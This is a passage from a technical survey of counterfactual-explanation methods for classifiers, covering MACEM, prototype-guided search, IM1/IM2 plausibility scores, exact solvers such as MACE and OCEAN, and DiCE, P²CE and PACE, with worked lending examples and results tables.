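*Simplex sampling* avoids the artificial order. It gives each possible value of a feature a non-negative number, and these numbers must sum to 1. The original input has a 1 for its actual value and 0 for the rest. During the search, a mixture such as (0.7, 0.3, 0) represents a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of B. MACEM draws values with those probabilities, queries the model on each draw and averages the scores. If the model's score is 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B, the mixture scores 0.38 on average, and shifting weight towards B raises the score smoothly.

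The team considers simplex sampling better grounded in theory but less practical. Each evaluation needs several queries, so at ten draws per evaluation, a search would take about 50,000 queries instead of 5,000. A feature with 30 possible values becomes 30 numbers, which makes the gradient harder to estimate, and the solver has to make each feature's numbers sum to 1 again after every step. If the final answer is still a mixture of values, it must be converted to one actual value to be usable. The experiments used only the frequency map.

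### The comparison with LIME

Dhurandhar and colleagues explained the predictions of decision trees with up to five levels and forests of 100 trees. They trained each model on a random 75% of the data, explained those it made on the rest, and averaged the results over ten repetitions.

LIME does not output pertinent positives or negatives, so the team built stand-ins from its weights. For the positive, they kept the features with positive weights and set those with negative weights to their base values. For the negative, they did the reverse. The table shows how often these stand-ins had the intended effect on the class. MACEM's success rate was 100% in every case.

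| Data set | LIME's positives: tree, forest | LIME's negatives: tree, forest |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 96.0%, 89.6% | 10.2%, 9.0% |
| FICO | 91.5%, 46.5% | 49.3%, 40.8% |
| Sky Survey | 58.5%, 47.3% | 25.0%, 39.8% |
| Vertebral Column | 33.3%, 91.0% | 44.9%, 19.2% |
| Olfaction | 79.2%, 74.2% | 13.2%, 19.2% |

MACEM's perfect score follows from its design, as CEM's did. If the team counted every test input, as its formula implies, the score also means that the search always found a result. That would be a real achievement on trees, where the theory guarantees little.

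The low scores for LIME's negatives mean much less. The refused applicant's above-average income and savings both count against refusal, so no feature has a positive weight for refusal. The stand-in therefore changes nothing and the lender refuses again, so LIME could not have passed the test. Even when some features do have positive weights, the stand-in moves them towards their base values, whereas a pertinent negative has to move features away from those values. Growing Spheres would have been a fairer comparison, because it also needs only queries and was designed to change the class.

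In a second test, the team reset features to their base values (or, for pertinent negatives, their original values), ranked them by the resulting change in the model's probability, and correlated that ranking with each method's. MACEM's correlations were higher than LIME's in 19 of 20 comparisons. They ranged from 0.20 to 0.82 and were lower for forests than for trees on four of the five data sets. On German Credit, MACEM's lead over LIME was at most 0.08.

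This test also favours MACEM. For a pertinent positive, MACEM measures a feature's importance by its distance from its base value, in standard deviations, and resetting a feature that is already at its base value has no effect. LIME's weights ignore base values. For a pertinent negative, MACEM measures importance by the size of the change, which can be misleading when a feature needs a large change because the model barely responds to it. IBM's *Explaining model transactions*, the documentation for a commercial service that offers both kinds of explanation, warns that the features they rank as most important are those to which the model is "least sensitive". By that rule, savings count as more important than income for the refused applicant, who needs 1 more of savings but only 0.5 more of income.

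The third test measured how many of the truly important features each method found. Nobody knew the ideal explanations, so the team used suitable training examples close to the base values as the standard. When MACEM's own answer was closer, they scored both methods against that answer instead. MACEM again led in 19 of 20 comparisons, but it is hard to know how much of the lead came from this rule.

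The comparison with the trees is more convincing, since anyone can read the path that an input takes through a small tree. For over 80% of the inputs in the German Credit and Olfaction data, the pertinent positives tended to match features near the top of the path, and the pertinent negatives those near the bottom. This makes sense, because the smallest change that moves an input into a different class usually involves the last few splits.

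### Two experts' opinions

The team also asked a finance expert and a neuroscientist who studies smell to review 50 explanations each and say whether each one was reasonable. The team didn't tell them which method had produced each explanation.

| Expert and model | Positives accepted: MACEM, LIME | Negatives accepted: MACEM, LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Finance, tree | 41, 34 | 39, 15 |
| Finance, forest | 44, 27 | 38, 19 |
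| Smell, tree | 43, 34 | 40, 18 |
| Smell, forest | 41, 32 | 39, 20 |

MACEM led every time. Its smallest lead, 41 against 34, could be due to chance with samples of 50, but the gaps for pertinent negatives are too large to be chance. Those gaps are also the least fair part of the comparison, because LIME's entries are the same stand-ins that usually failed to change the class.

As with CEM's invoices, the experts' approval is poor evidence of fidelity. On the German Credit tree, only about 10% of LIME's stand-in negatives changed the class, which would be about five in a sample of 50, yet the finance expert accepted 15. MACEM's negatives always changed the class, but the same expert rejected 11 of them.

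## 2019 to 2020: steering the search with class prototypes

MACEM uses most of its queries to find which direction to move the input. In *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, Van Looveren and Klaise (2019) set the direction in advance. They picked a representative point of another class, called a prototype, and pulled the input towards it. Seldon, the London company where both worked, publishes the method's code.

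They also objected to CEM's autoencoder penalty because it keeps a changed image close to real data in general but not to real data of its new class. In one example, a search with this penalty altered a handwritten 5 until the network classified it as a 3. The image still looked like a 5, and the autoencoder reconstructed it as a clear 5.

They make the same point about house prices. Suppose a model values a house below £500,000, and adding bedrooms on paper raises the valuation above that figure. Only one feature has changed, so the new house is still fairly close to the data as a whole. But its floor area is typical of a cheaper house, so it doesn't resemble the houses that sell for more than £500,000.

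### A target inside the other class

The method needs a sample of the training data and an *encoder*, the half of an autoencoder that compresses an input into a shorter list of numbers. It works as follows:

1. Query the model on every example in the sample and sort the examples by predicted class.
2. Encode the original input and all the examples.
3. For each class except the original one, take the K encodings nearest to the original's and average them. The average is that class's prototype.
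4. Choose the class with the nearest prototype.
5. Search for a small change δ that alters the prediction, with a penalty for distance from the chosen prototype.

In full, the search minimises

c · f(δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x₀ + δ − AE(x₀ + δ)‖₂² + θ‖ENC(x₀ + δ) − proto‖₂².

The first four terms come from CEM: the hinge loss f (the *prediction term*), the two parts of the elastic net, and the autoencoder penalty, which is now optional. The last term is new. ENC is the encoder, and θ sets how strongly the term pulls towards the prototype. The solver is again FISTA, but features may now move in either direction, so the result is a counterfactual rather than a pertinent negative.

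Users can also choose the foil, which CEM did not allow. For example, they can steer a handwritten 9 towards the 7s even if the 4s are closer, according to *CFProto*, Seldon's documentation for the method.

With a small K, the prototype is close to the original input and may lie near the decision boundary. A larger K gives a more typical member of the class, and Van Looveren and Klaise found that increasing K improved the digits at first. The digits got worse when K covered the whole class, because the average then included examples close to other classes.

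Without an encoder, the method uses a *k-d tree*, a data structure that finds near neighbours quickly. It builds one tree per class, measures distances in the original features, and takes the k-th nearest example from each tree. The closest of these becomes the prototype, so the target is a real data point.

### From 1,568 queries per step to one

When they can only query the model, Van Looveren and Klaise estimate the gradient one feature at a time, using two queries for each. A 28-by-28 image therefore requires 1,568 queries (28 × 28 × 2) at every step.

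Only the prediction term depends on the model, so setting c to zero removes the need for these queries. The prototype still pulls the input towards another class, and the solver needs only one query per step to check whether the prediction has changed. As in CEM, it keeps the smallest change that alters the prediction.

On a laptop, 100 steps took 54.64 seconds with numerical gradients and 0.53 seconds without the prediction term. Van Looveren and Klaise describe this as a speed-up of about 100 times. With the autoencoder penalty included, 100 steps took 0.72 seconds, about 76 times faster than with numerical gradients.

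These figures assume equal numbers of steps, but the prototype also reduces how many are needed. When gradients were available, the search took 5,158 steps without the prototype or the autoencoder penalty, and 777 when the prototype replaced the prediction term. If numerical gradients need the same 5,158 steps, explaining one digit would take about 8.1 million queries and 47 minutes, compared with 777 queries and about four seconds with the prototype.

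Labelling the training sample adds one query per example, or up to 60,000 for the full set of training digits, but the labels can be reused for every later explanation. Without the prediction term, the method also needs only the predicted class, so it can work on decision trees and on services that return nothing else. But an outsider with query access may not have the training data.

### Speed, plausibility and sparsity

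To measure plausibility, Van Looveren and Klaise introduced two scores, IM1 and IM2. Both use autoencoders trained on different parts of the data. Let x′ be the counterfactual, AE_new an autoencoder that has seen only its new class, AE_old one that has seen only the original class, and AE one that has seen every class. Then

IM1 = ‖x′ − AE_new(x′)‖₂² / (‖x′ − AE_old(x′)‖₂² + ε)

IM2 = ‖AE_new(x′) − AE(x′)‖₂² / (‖x′‖₁ + ε),

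where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Lower is better for both. An IM1 below 1 means that the new class's autoencoder reconstructs the counterfactual better than the original class's does. A low IM2 means that the new class's autoencoder and the general one give similar reconstructions. The 5 that the network took for a 3 had an IM1 of 1.81 and an IM2 of 0.15. With a prototype, the search turned the same 5 into a recognisable 6, which scored 1.04 and 0.12.

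They compared six versions of the objective, all including the elastic net, on handwritten digits. They had full access to the network and generated 1,500 counterfactuals for each version.

| Other terms in the objective | Seconds | Steps | IM1 | IM2 × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 13.06 | 5,158 | 1.56 | 1.65 |
| Prediction, autoencoder | 8.40 | 2,380 | 1.36 | 1.60 |
| Prediction, prototype | 3.06 | 835 | 1.16 | 1.09 |
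| Prediction, autoencoder, prototype | 2.31 | 497 | 1.21 | 1.26 |
| Prototype | 1.93 | 777 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Autoencoder, prototype | 4.01 | 1,116 | 1.19 | 1.27 |

Most of the first version's running time went to searching for a workable value of c, and adding the prototype made this search much shorter. The prototype also improved IM1 and IM2 more than the autoencoder penalty did, and using the two together made both scores worse than using the prototype alone.

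Even the best average IM1 was 1.10, which means that, by this measure, the counterfactuals were on average still slightly closer to their original class than to their new one.

A second experiment used 30 features measured from cell nuclei in breast tumours, with prototypes from k-d trees. Replacing the prediction term with the prototype cut the time from 2.68 to 0.22 seconds and the number of steps from 2,752 to 182. IM1 fell from 2.07 to 0.88. But the test set contained only 19 tumours, each explained five times from different random seeds.

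Sparsity got worse in both experiments. The version with only the prediction term and the elastic net made the smallest changes, as one would expect, since no other term competed with keeping the change small. Van Looveren and Klaise argue that the larger changes to the tumours made more sense. The data contain three values for each of ten attributes, such as the mean radius and the worst radius. With a prototype, the search tended to change several values of the same attribute together. If the worst radius increases, the mean radius should usually increase too.

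They also evaluated the digits without IM1 or IM2, using a statistical test of how well each version's counterfactuals matched real digits of the new class. In the classes with more than 200 counterfactuals per version, the test mostly rejected a match for the two versions without a prototype. Pooling the classes would have hidden this, because the sparsest counterfactuals still looked like the digits they came from. As a group they resembled real digits, even though the network had put them in the wrong classes.

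### Whose direction is it?

Suppose the nearest approved applicant in the lender's data has an income of 1 and savings of 3. The refused applicant is at (0.5, 1), so the prototype is 0.5 higher in income and 2 higher in savings. If we drop the prediction term, and also the L1 penalty for simplicity, the search moves in a straight line towards the prototype. Moving a fraction t of the way adds 2 × 0.5t + 2t = 3t to the score, which has to rise by 1, so the decision changes a third of the way along.

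| Search | Income | Savings | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest change | +0.40 | +0.20 | 0.447 |
| Towards the prototype | +0.17 | +0.67 | 0.69 |

The new answer is valid, but the change it proposes is about one and a half times as large as necessary. It raises savings four times as much as income, even though this lender gives a unit of income twice the weight of a unit of savings. The direction of the change comes from the approved applicant, not from the lender's rule.

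Lenders with different rules can produce the same explanation. A second lender ignores income and approves anyone with savings of at least 1.67, while a third ignores savings and approves anyone with an income of at least 0.67. Both would refuse the applicant and approve the prototype. If the prototype is the same for all three lenders, the search stops at the same point for each. The model affects only which examples can serve as prototypes and where the search stops.

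Restoring one feature at a time would tell these lenders apart. The original lender refuses again if either change is undone, while the lender that ignores income still approves if the income change is undone. This check takes two extra queries, but the method doesn't include it.

Restoring the prediction term may not help much. With c = 1 and θ = 10 (the lowest θ that Van Looveren and Klaise tested), the prototype initially pulls income and savings with strengths of 10 and 40, while the lender's score pulls them with strengths of 2 and 1. The combined pull on savings is still more than three times the pull on income.

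This is a serious loss of fidelity for someone who wants to know what the lender responds to. Van Looveren and Klaise use a house-price example to show why they wanted counterfactuals that resemble real members of the new class. If people who get loans usually have large savings, an applicant may find a path towards those people more useful than the shortest path to the boundary.

However, the method only partly achieves this. The solver keeps the smallest change that works, so the altered application is twice as far from the approved prototype it was supposed to resemble as it is from the original application.

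### Distances between categories

MACEM's frequency map orders a category's values by how common they are. For levels of education in US census data, the order is high-school graduate, bachelor's, dropout, associate's, master's, professional school, doctorate. A small step from a bachelor's degree could therefore lead to "dropout". Van Looveren and Klaise object that such an order has nothing to do with what the values mean, and use two existing methods to learn distances between categories.

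The *Modified Value Distance Metric* (MVDM) uses the model's predictions. For two values v and w of a category, the distance is

d(v, w) = Σ |pᵢ(v) − pᵢ(w)|,

where pᵢ(v) is the share of examples with value v that the model puts in class i. Suppose a lender approves 60% of clerks, 50% of drivers and 10% of students. Clerks and drivers are |0.6 − 0.5| + |0.4 − 0.5| = 0.2 apart, while clerks and students are 1.0 apart. With only two classes, MVDM simply orders the jobs by approval rate.

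The *Association-Based Distance Metric* (ABDM) uses the other features instead. Two jobs are close if the people who hold them have similar incomes, ages, education and so on. ABDM uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* to measure how much the distribution of each other feature differs between people with one job and people with the other, then adds up the results. For education, this produced the natural order from dropout to doctorate.

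ABDM can fail when a categorical feature is unrelated to the other features, because it relies on them to separate the feature's values. Van Looveren and Klaise recommend MVDM for these cases. But MVDM can separate values that make no difference to the model's output. If clerks earn more than students, a lending model that uses only income and savings will approve clerks more often than students, and MVDM will separate the two jobs even though the model doesn't use job as an input.

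The method then turns the distances into positions on a line, so the search can treat the category as a number. *Multidimensional scaling* places the category's values on a plane, matching the learned distances between them as closely as possible. The method takes the outermost value as the origin and uses each value's distance from it as that value's position on the line. Two very different values can therefore get the same position if they are equally far from the origin in different directions. Before each query, the method rounds to the nearest actual category value, as MACEM does.

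In one example from the census data, a model predicted that a 46-year-old man with a high-school education and a private-sector job earned at most $50,000 a year. In the counterfactual, he had a bachelor's degree and a state government job. The change is easy to understand, but one example and one sensible ordering do not show that learned distances generally produce better counterfactuals than frequency maps.

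### Later tests of IM1 and IM2

Other researchers adopted the two scores but soon disagreed about which worked. In *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties*, Schut, Key and colleagues (2021) compared real digits from the target class, which are ideal counterfactuals in this respect, with random images from a different data set. IM1 separated the two groups, but IM2 did not differ significantly between them, so the researchers used only IM1.

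Labaien, de Carlos and Zugasti (2021), in *DA-DGCEx*, reached the opposite conclusion. They showed two cases in which the prototype method's digits looked less realistic than their own method's, yet had much lower IM1 scores. The IM2 scores were consistent with how the digits looked. Two cases are thin evidence, and Labaien and colleagues had an interest in the result, because their method beat the prototype method on IM2 but only matched it on IM1.

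Schut and colleagues' own results also cast doubt on IM1. They included an *adversarial attack*, an algorithm that looks for small changes that fool a classifier, whether or not the result is realistic. The table gives the average IM1 scores.

| Data | Attack | Prototype method | Schut and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.11 | 1.12 | 0.98 |
| Breast tumours | 1.06 | 2.81 | 0.89 |
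| Boston house prices | 1.50 | 2.55 | 0.85 |

The attack did about as well as the prototype method on digits and much better on the other two data sets. Either the prototype method's results were no more realistic than the attack's, or IM1 could not detect the difference.

Schut and colleagues' score of 2.81 for the tumours is also far worse than the 0.94 that Van Looveren and Klaise reported for the same version of the objective. They used the published code and settings, and repeated the test with only 19 tumours, but could not reproduce the original result. On digits, they made the prototype method's task harder than in the original test by choosing the target class at random from a list of suitable classes instead of letting the search pick the nearest.

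Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021) identified several reasons why IM1 can mislead in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*. Tiny changes can get good scores, presumably because they add almost nothing to the reconstruction error even when the autoencoders do not preserve them. Some classes are also easier to reconstruct than others, which lowers IM1 whenever they are the target. No standard autoencoders are publicly available, so each team trains its own. Even scaling the pixels differently can make a comparison invalid, so IM1 scores should not be compared across papers.

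IM1 is also a ratio, so it doesn't show how large the errors are. Suppose the autoencoders for the new and old classes have errors of 20 and 25 on one counterfactual, and 2 and 1.6 on another. The first gets the better score, 0.8 against 1.25, although both autoencoders reconstruct the second far more accurately. Hvilshøj and colleagues cite other researchers' suggestion to report the two parts of each score separately.

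Not all of these problems weaken the original comparison. Van Looveren and Klaise used the same autoencoders for all six versions of the objective. If IM1 favours tiny changes, the version with only the prediction term and the elastic net should have benefited, because it made the smallest ones, but it scored worst. The larger doubt is whether the improvement extends beyond simple data. On more complex images, Hvilshøj and colleagues found that the IM1 and IM2 scores of three very different methods were almost statistically indistinguishable. They had expected the prototype method to produce better-looking images than a plain gradient search like that of Wachter and colleagues, but in most cases the two were about equally good.

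They proposed one alternative called the *oracle score*, the share of counterfactuals that a second, separately trained classifier puts in the same class as the first. Tiny changes that exploit one network's flaws often fail on another, so they should score badly. The oracle score can still be wrong if the two classifiers share a flaw.

### Later comparisons and the Alibi library

The prototype method was faster than CEM-style searches, but it still solves a new optimisation problem for every input. Labaien and colleagues instead trained a network to produce counterfactuals directly. The network took 0.14 seconds per digit, compared with 17.40 seconds for the prototype method with the prediction term included. Training the network also takes time, so this approach is most useful for someone who needs many explanations of the same model.

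Furman and colleagues found in their 2026 benchmark that the prototype method was the slowest of the methods for explaining single decisions. It averaged 474.4 seconds, compared with 11.7 seconds for a method based on a generative model, and they called it impractical for large-scale use. The prediction term may partly explain why it was slow. The benchmark's models run in PyTorch, but the published code for the prototype method computes gradients automatically only for models in TensorFlow or Keras. For any other model, it has to estimate gradients by querying the model, unless the user drops the prediction term.

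In the benchmark, the method's explanations were also the second sparsest, after those of a method called DiCE. This is consistent with Van Looveren and Klaise's original finding that prototypes reduce sparsity, because they compared the method with a simpler version of itself rather than with other methods. Prototypes were mainly meant to make explanations plausible, but Furman and colleagues singled out two other methods for plausibility, both of which use generative models.

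The published code is in Alibi, Seldon's open-source explanation library, which also contains CEM and a version of Wachter and colleagues' method. Alibi's *Introduction* still lists the prototype method, for image and tabular classifiers. It also lists a newer counterfactual method based on reinforcement learning, which works with any model the user can query.

Alibi's version explains one input at a time. Setting the starting value of c to 0 and running a single round removes the prediction term. Users can also set a minimum *trust score*, which is the counterfactual's distance from the original class's prototype divided by its distance from the new class's prototype. A minimum of 1 would reject any counterfactual that is still closer to the original class, which could keep the search from stopping too soon after it crosses the boundary. The default minimum of 0 rejects nothing. Seldon says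 the prototype averages every member of the class unless the user chooses a smaller number, although Van Looveren and Klaise had found that averaging every member made the digits less plausible.

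## 2019 to 2026: exact solvers, evolutionary search and the limits of computation

A gradient search can find a change that alters the decision, but it can't prove that no smaller one exists, because it evaluates the model only at the points it visits, whereas a proof has to rule out every input closer to the original. Parmentier and Vidal (2021) point out in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* that different starting points can also give the same person different explanations.

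*Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) reports that heuristic methods have returned changes more than ten times larger than necessary. The excess also varies between people, so one refused applicant might get a nearly minimal target while another gets one far harder than the lender requires.

Exact solvers avoid this by ruling out whole regions of inputs at once. They use the model's structure, so they need full access to the model.

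### Branch and bound on a linear model

An *integer program* is an optimisation problem in which some of the variables must be whole numbers. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, used one to find counterfactuals for linear classifiers. Solvers usually handle such problems by *branch and bound*. Suppose the refused applicant's income can rise only in pay grades of 0.3, savings can take any value, and we want the smallest change under L1:

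1. Ignore the pay grades. The smallest change is then 0.5 more income, or 1.67 grades. This is not allowed, but it shows that no allowed change can be smaller than 0.5.
2. Split the problem into two branches, one with at most one grade and one with at least two.
3. With at most one grade, the smallest change is one grade plus 0.4 more savings, a total of 0.7.
4. With at least two grades, the smallest change is exactly two, a total of 0.6.
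5. Discard the branch with at most one grade, since nothing in it can be smaller than 0.7. The answer is two grades.

The solver has proved that 0.6 is the minimum without trying every combination. Larger problems need many more splits, but one good solution often lets the solver discard most branches early.

### MACE: halving the distance

*Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2019) extended exact search to decision trees, forests and small neural networks. Its method, MACE, translates the model into a logical formula. Each leaf of a tree becomes a statement of the conditions that lead to it and the resulting class. In a *ReLU* neural network, each hidden unit passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so it becomes a statement with two cases.

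A logic solver can then determine whether any input satisfies a given set of formulas. With distances scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the search works as follows:

1. Set the lower limit to 0 and the upper limit to 1.
2. Let r be the midpoint. Run the solver to determine whether any input within distance r receives a different prediction.
3. If one exists, the solver returns it and r becomes the new upper limit. If none exists, r becomes the new lower limit.
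4. Repeat until the limits are close enough together.

Suppose we measure the refused applicant's change by its largest single component. The smallest change then raises income and savings by 1/3 each. The solver finds a counterfactual within 0.5, none within 0.25, one within 0.375, and so on. After seven calls, the lower and upper limits on the smallest distance are 0.328 and 0.336, less than 0.01 apart. The lower limit is a certificate, because the solver has proved that no counterfactual exists within that distance.

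The "model-agnostic" in MACE's name means only that the method accepts any model that can be written as a suitable program. It can't explain a remote model from queries alone.

Karimi and colleagues tested MACE on census, credit-card and bail data, using 500 people who had received the unfavourable prediction in each test. One competing method returned the closest person in the data with the desired prediction. The table shows how much shorter MACE's changes were than that method's, and how long MACE took, using L1 distance and limits within 0.00001 of each other.

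| Model | Reduction in distance: census, credit, bail | Average time: census, credit, bail |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 81%, 96%, 5% | 20 s, 18 s, 9 s |
| Random forest | 82%, 97%, 6% | 85 s, 90 s, 20 s |
| Logistic regression | 93%, 82%, 6% | 7 s, 25 s, 0.7 s |
| Neural network | 93%, 96%, 3% | 12.4 h, 1.3 h, 4.3 min |

Across all the competing methods and distance measures, the average reductions in distance were 70.2% on the census data, 75.4% on the credit data and 21.1% on the bail data. The reduction on the bail data was probably smaller because those data have only five features and over 5,000 people, so they usually included someone almost as close as the nearest possible counterfactual. None of the competitors was a gradient search, so these figures don't measure how far Wachter and colleagues' method falls short of the smallest possible change.

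The integer program from *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* was a stronger competitor. For logistic regression under L1, MACE's changes were only 5% shorter on the census data and 10% on the bail data, but 42% shorter on the credit data. The integer program took about two seconds or less. However, an integer program is exact only for the problem it encodes. The published software did not support ordered categories such as levels of education, so Karimi and colleagues had to round its answers. After rounding, only 18% of the answers on the census data were possible combinations of values.

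The neural network shows how quickly exact search becomes impractical. With only 20 hidden units and two cases per unit, the search may have to rule out up to about a million combinations. The paper's text gives the longest average time as three hours, but its results include the 12.4 hours in the table.

Users can add conditions to the formula, such as a ban on changing a person's age. For the forest on the census data, 20.4% of the closest counterfactuals under L1 changed age. Banning such changes doubled the distance, on average, for the people affected. Karimi and colleagues took this as a sign that the forest depended strongly on age.

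A solver can also prove that no counterfactual exists under the user's conditions. State, Ruggieri and Turini (2023), in *Reason to explain*, built an interactive tool for decision trees that uses this ability. In their invented dialogue, a 35-year-old whose credit application has failed learns that being ten years older would change the decision. The applicant then limits the search to people aged 35 or under, and the tool finds that the model would always refuse them. If a heuristic search had found nothing, the applicant could not have known whether it had missed a counterfactual. When the tree is a surrogate for another model, however, the proof applies only to the tree.

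### Forests and boosted trees

Each leaf of a tree covers one box of inputs, so finding a counterfactual for a forest means choosing one leaf from every tree. With 100 trees of 32 leaves each, there are about 10¹⁵⁰ combinations. Most are contradictory, because one leaf might require an income above 1 and another an income below 0.5.

Parmentier and Vidal formulated this as an integer program that solvers could handle quickly. Earlier versions had used a yes-or-no variable for every leaf and for every level of every numerical feature. Their method, OCEAN, uses one for each level of depth in each tree, recording whether the input goes left or right there. For 100 trees five levels deep, this takes 500 variables, while the earlier versions needed 3,200 for the leaves alone. Further constraints ensure that one set of feature values fits all the chosen branches. Parmentier and Vidal report finding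 optimal explanations within seconds for data with over fifty features and forests with hundreds of trees.

They also added a plausibility condition based on an *isolation forest*, a set of random trees that separate data points. An unusual point tends to end up alone after only a few splits, so a short path marks an outlier. Since an isolation forest is also a forest, the same kind of constraints can require the counterfactual's average path to be long enough that it doesn't count as an outlier.

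Khouna and colleagues later replaced the integer program with *constraint programming*, which rules out inconsistent choices directly. If a forest splits income only at 0.2, 0.7 and 1.1, it treats all incomes between 0.2 and 0.7 alike. Their method, CPCF, can therefore choose among four income ranges without losing accuracy. They compared it with OCEAN on ten data sets, using ensembles of 100 trees with up to five levels and a limit of 15 minutes per explanation. Both methods proved their answers optimal in over 99% of cases.

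For forests whose trees contribute probabilities, median times across data sets ranged from 1.4 to 11.6 seconds for CPCF and from 5.8 to 61.9 seconds for OCEAN. When each tree cast a single vote, another logic-based solver was faster than both. MACE was much slower throughout.

Without the isolation forest, 96% of CPCF's counterfactuals passed as plausible on census data, but only 18% did on measurements of seeds. With it, all of them passed, but CPCF took two to eleven times as long. So the smallest change is often implausible, and an exact solver makes this clearer because search error can't be the reason.

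### DiCE and evolutionary search

Wachter and colleagues had favoured giving people several counterfactuals. Karimi and colleagues produced them by running MACE repeatedly and requiring each counterfactual to differ from the previous ones. For a borrower whose last payment was $40, one counterfactual was to pay $1,448, and another was to pay $1,241 and reduce the latest bill to zero.

DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), which Mothilal, Sharma and Tan introduced in 2020, searches for several counterfactuals together. It minimises a weighted sum that favours changed predictions, small changes and differences between the counterfactuals. The original version follows gradients. Another version needs only queries and uses *evolutionary search*, which generally works like this:

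1. Create a population of changed inputs.
2. Query the model on each and score the results.
3. Keep the best, combine features from pairs of them, and alter a few features at random.
4. Repeat with the new population.

Evolutionary search doesn't need a gradient, so it works on decision trees, and it can swap one job for another without placing jobs on a numerical scale. *NICE* describes a similar method called GeCo, which favours changing few features and is comparatively fast. But Artelt and colleagues note that evolutionary methods, like gradient searches, can't guarantee optimal answers.

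A weighted sum also requires someone to decide in advance how much extra distance to accept in exchange for changing one fewer feature. Dandl and colleagues (2020) instead used evolutionary search with several objectives to look for *Pareto-optimal* counterfactuals. A counterfactual is Pareto-optimal if no other is better on one objective and at least as good on the rest. For the refused applicant, raising savings by 1 is not Pareto-optimal, because raising income by 0.5 is a smaller change and involves no more features. Raising income and savings by a third each is Pareto-optimal, because any counterfactual must change at least one feature by a third or more. Raising income alone is also Pareto-optimal, because it changes only one feature. The applicant can then choose between these two.

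### P²CE: a grid and an outlier filter

De Oliveira, Valdrighi and Raimundo (2026), in *P2CE*, search for Pareto-optimal counterfactuals by branch and bound instead of evolution. Their method allows each feature a limited set of values, such as ten possible incomes. Even so, ten features with ten values each give ten billion combinations. The search changes one feature at a time, starting with the smallest changes, and abandons a branch in any of these cases:

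- It has already found a counterfactual that is at least as good on every objective.
- The branch changes more features than the user allows.
- An isolation forest classifies the changed input as an outlier, whatever values the remaining features take.
- The remaining features could not raise the score enough to change the decision.

For the last test, P²CE uses SHAP values, which divide a score among the features. It takes the current score, subtracts what the remaining features contribute, and adds the most that each of them contributes for anyone in the data. The refused applicant has a score of −1, and savings contribute 1 to it. If savings never contribute more than 1.5 to anyone's score, changing savings alone can bring the score to at most −1 − 1 + 1.5 = −0.5, so the search can skip all changes to savings alone.

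An earlier method, MAPOCAM, calculates this limit exactly, but only for some models, such as tree ensembles. P²CE's version works for any model but is not always correct. In a nonlinear model, changing one feature can alter another's contribution, and the correction for this depends on the input the search is trying to find. De Oliveira and colleagues argue that the correction is usually small, but admit that errors in the SHAP values could make the search abandon a useful branch. The Pareto guarantee is therefore weaker in practice than in theory, and it never covers values missing from the grid.

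The methods were compared on 50 people from each of three data sets. The table shows the results for a neural network, using three objectives: the average change, the largest change and the number of changes. *Hypervolume* measures how good the whole set of trade-offs is, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Data | MAPOCAM: hypervolume, outliers, time | P²CE | DiCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.45, 14%, 49.6 s | 0.44, 5%, 9.3 s | 0.24, 20%, 0.2 s |
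| Taiwan (credit cards) | 0.41, 11%, 118.5 s | 0.39, 1%, 0.8 s | 0.27, 93%, 0.3 s |
| Census | 0.42, 58%, 6.2 s | 0.40, 11%, 2.3 s | 0.27, 87%, 0.2 s |

P²CE came close to MAPOCAM's trade-offs with far fewer outliers and in much less time. It did less well with a tree ensemble on the census data, where its hypervolume was 0.48 and MAPOCAM's was 0.58. DiCE was the fastest but had the most outliers. Its hypervolume was low partly because the measure favours small changes, while DiCE also optimises for differences among its counterfactuals.

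In one example from the census data, an unmarried person worked 30 hours a week. Two of DiCE's four suggestions involved working 97 hours a week. P²CE offered more realistic alternatives, such as working 52 hours or getting a degree, but all three of its suggestions also required the person to get married. An outlier filter only checks whether such people are common in the data, so it can let through unreasonable advice.

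### PACE: rules for what may change

*PACE* (Iakovets, Samarathunga and colleagues, 2026) instead uses explicit rules for which changes to a person's census record are allowed. Age and sex stay fixed, education can move by one level, working hours can change by up to ten a week, and each job can change only to a few related ones. A logic program lists every allowed change to one feature, then to several at once, and a neural network classifies each result.

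They tested 1,000 people. "Plausibility" here means the share of explanations that obey the rules.

| Method | Validity | Plausibility | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACE | 0.240 | 1.000 | 1.24 |
| DiCE | 0.742 | 0.042 | 1.95 |
| Random search | 0.778 | 0.027 | 1.67 |

PACE's plausibility is perfect by design, but it found no counterfactual for 76% of people. This result may still be useful, since it suggests that no modest change would have helped them. When PACE did find a counterfactual, it took about five queries on average, whereas MACEM needs about 5,000 to find a pertinent negative.

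The rules about which changes are allowed matter more than the search method. When Iakovets and colleagues restricted random search to the allowed changes, it matched PACE's validity of 0.295 on a sample of 200 people. A complete search helped only once they loosened the rules. With about 700 allowed changes per person, it succeeded for 76.7% of people, compared with 66.7% for a random search limited to 80 candidates.

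Counterfactuals that obeyed the rules were also closer to real people in the data. Their average distance to the five nearest people was 0.354, compared with 0.944 for unrestricted search. This supports the rules using a measure that does not depend on them. But the test covered only one data set and five features. The rules are also questionable because they allow a person to go from a bachelor's degree back to an associate's degree, so even a score of 1.000 does not mean that a person could follow the advice.

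### Which models allow an efficient answer

An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that such algorithms can solve, and NP is the class whose "yes" answers they can check, given a suitable proof. An *NP-hard* problem is at least as hard as everything in NP, and an *NP-complete* problem is an NP-hard one that is itself in NP. If P and NP differ, as most researchers believe but nobody has proved, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every case of an NP-hard problem.

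Artelt and colleagues collected the known results for the smallest change that alters a decision.

| Model | Finding the smallest change |
|---|---|
| Single decision tree | Polynomial time |
| Perceptron (a linear rule like the lender's) | Polynomial time |
| ReLU network | NP-complete |
| Ensemble of perceptrons | NP-complete |
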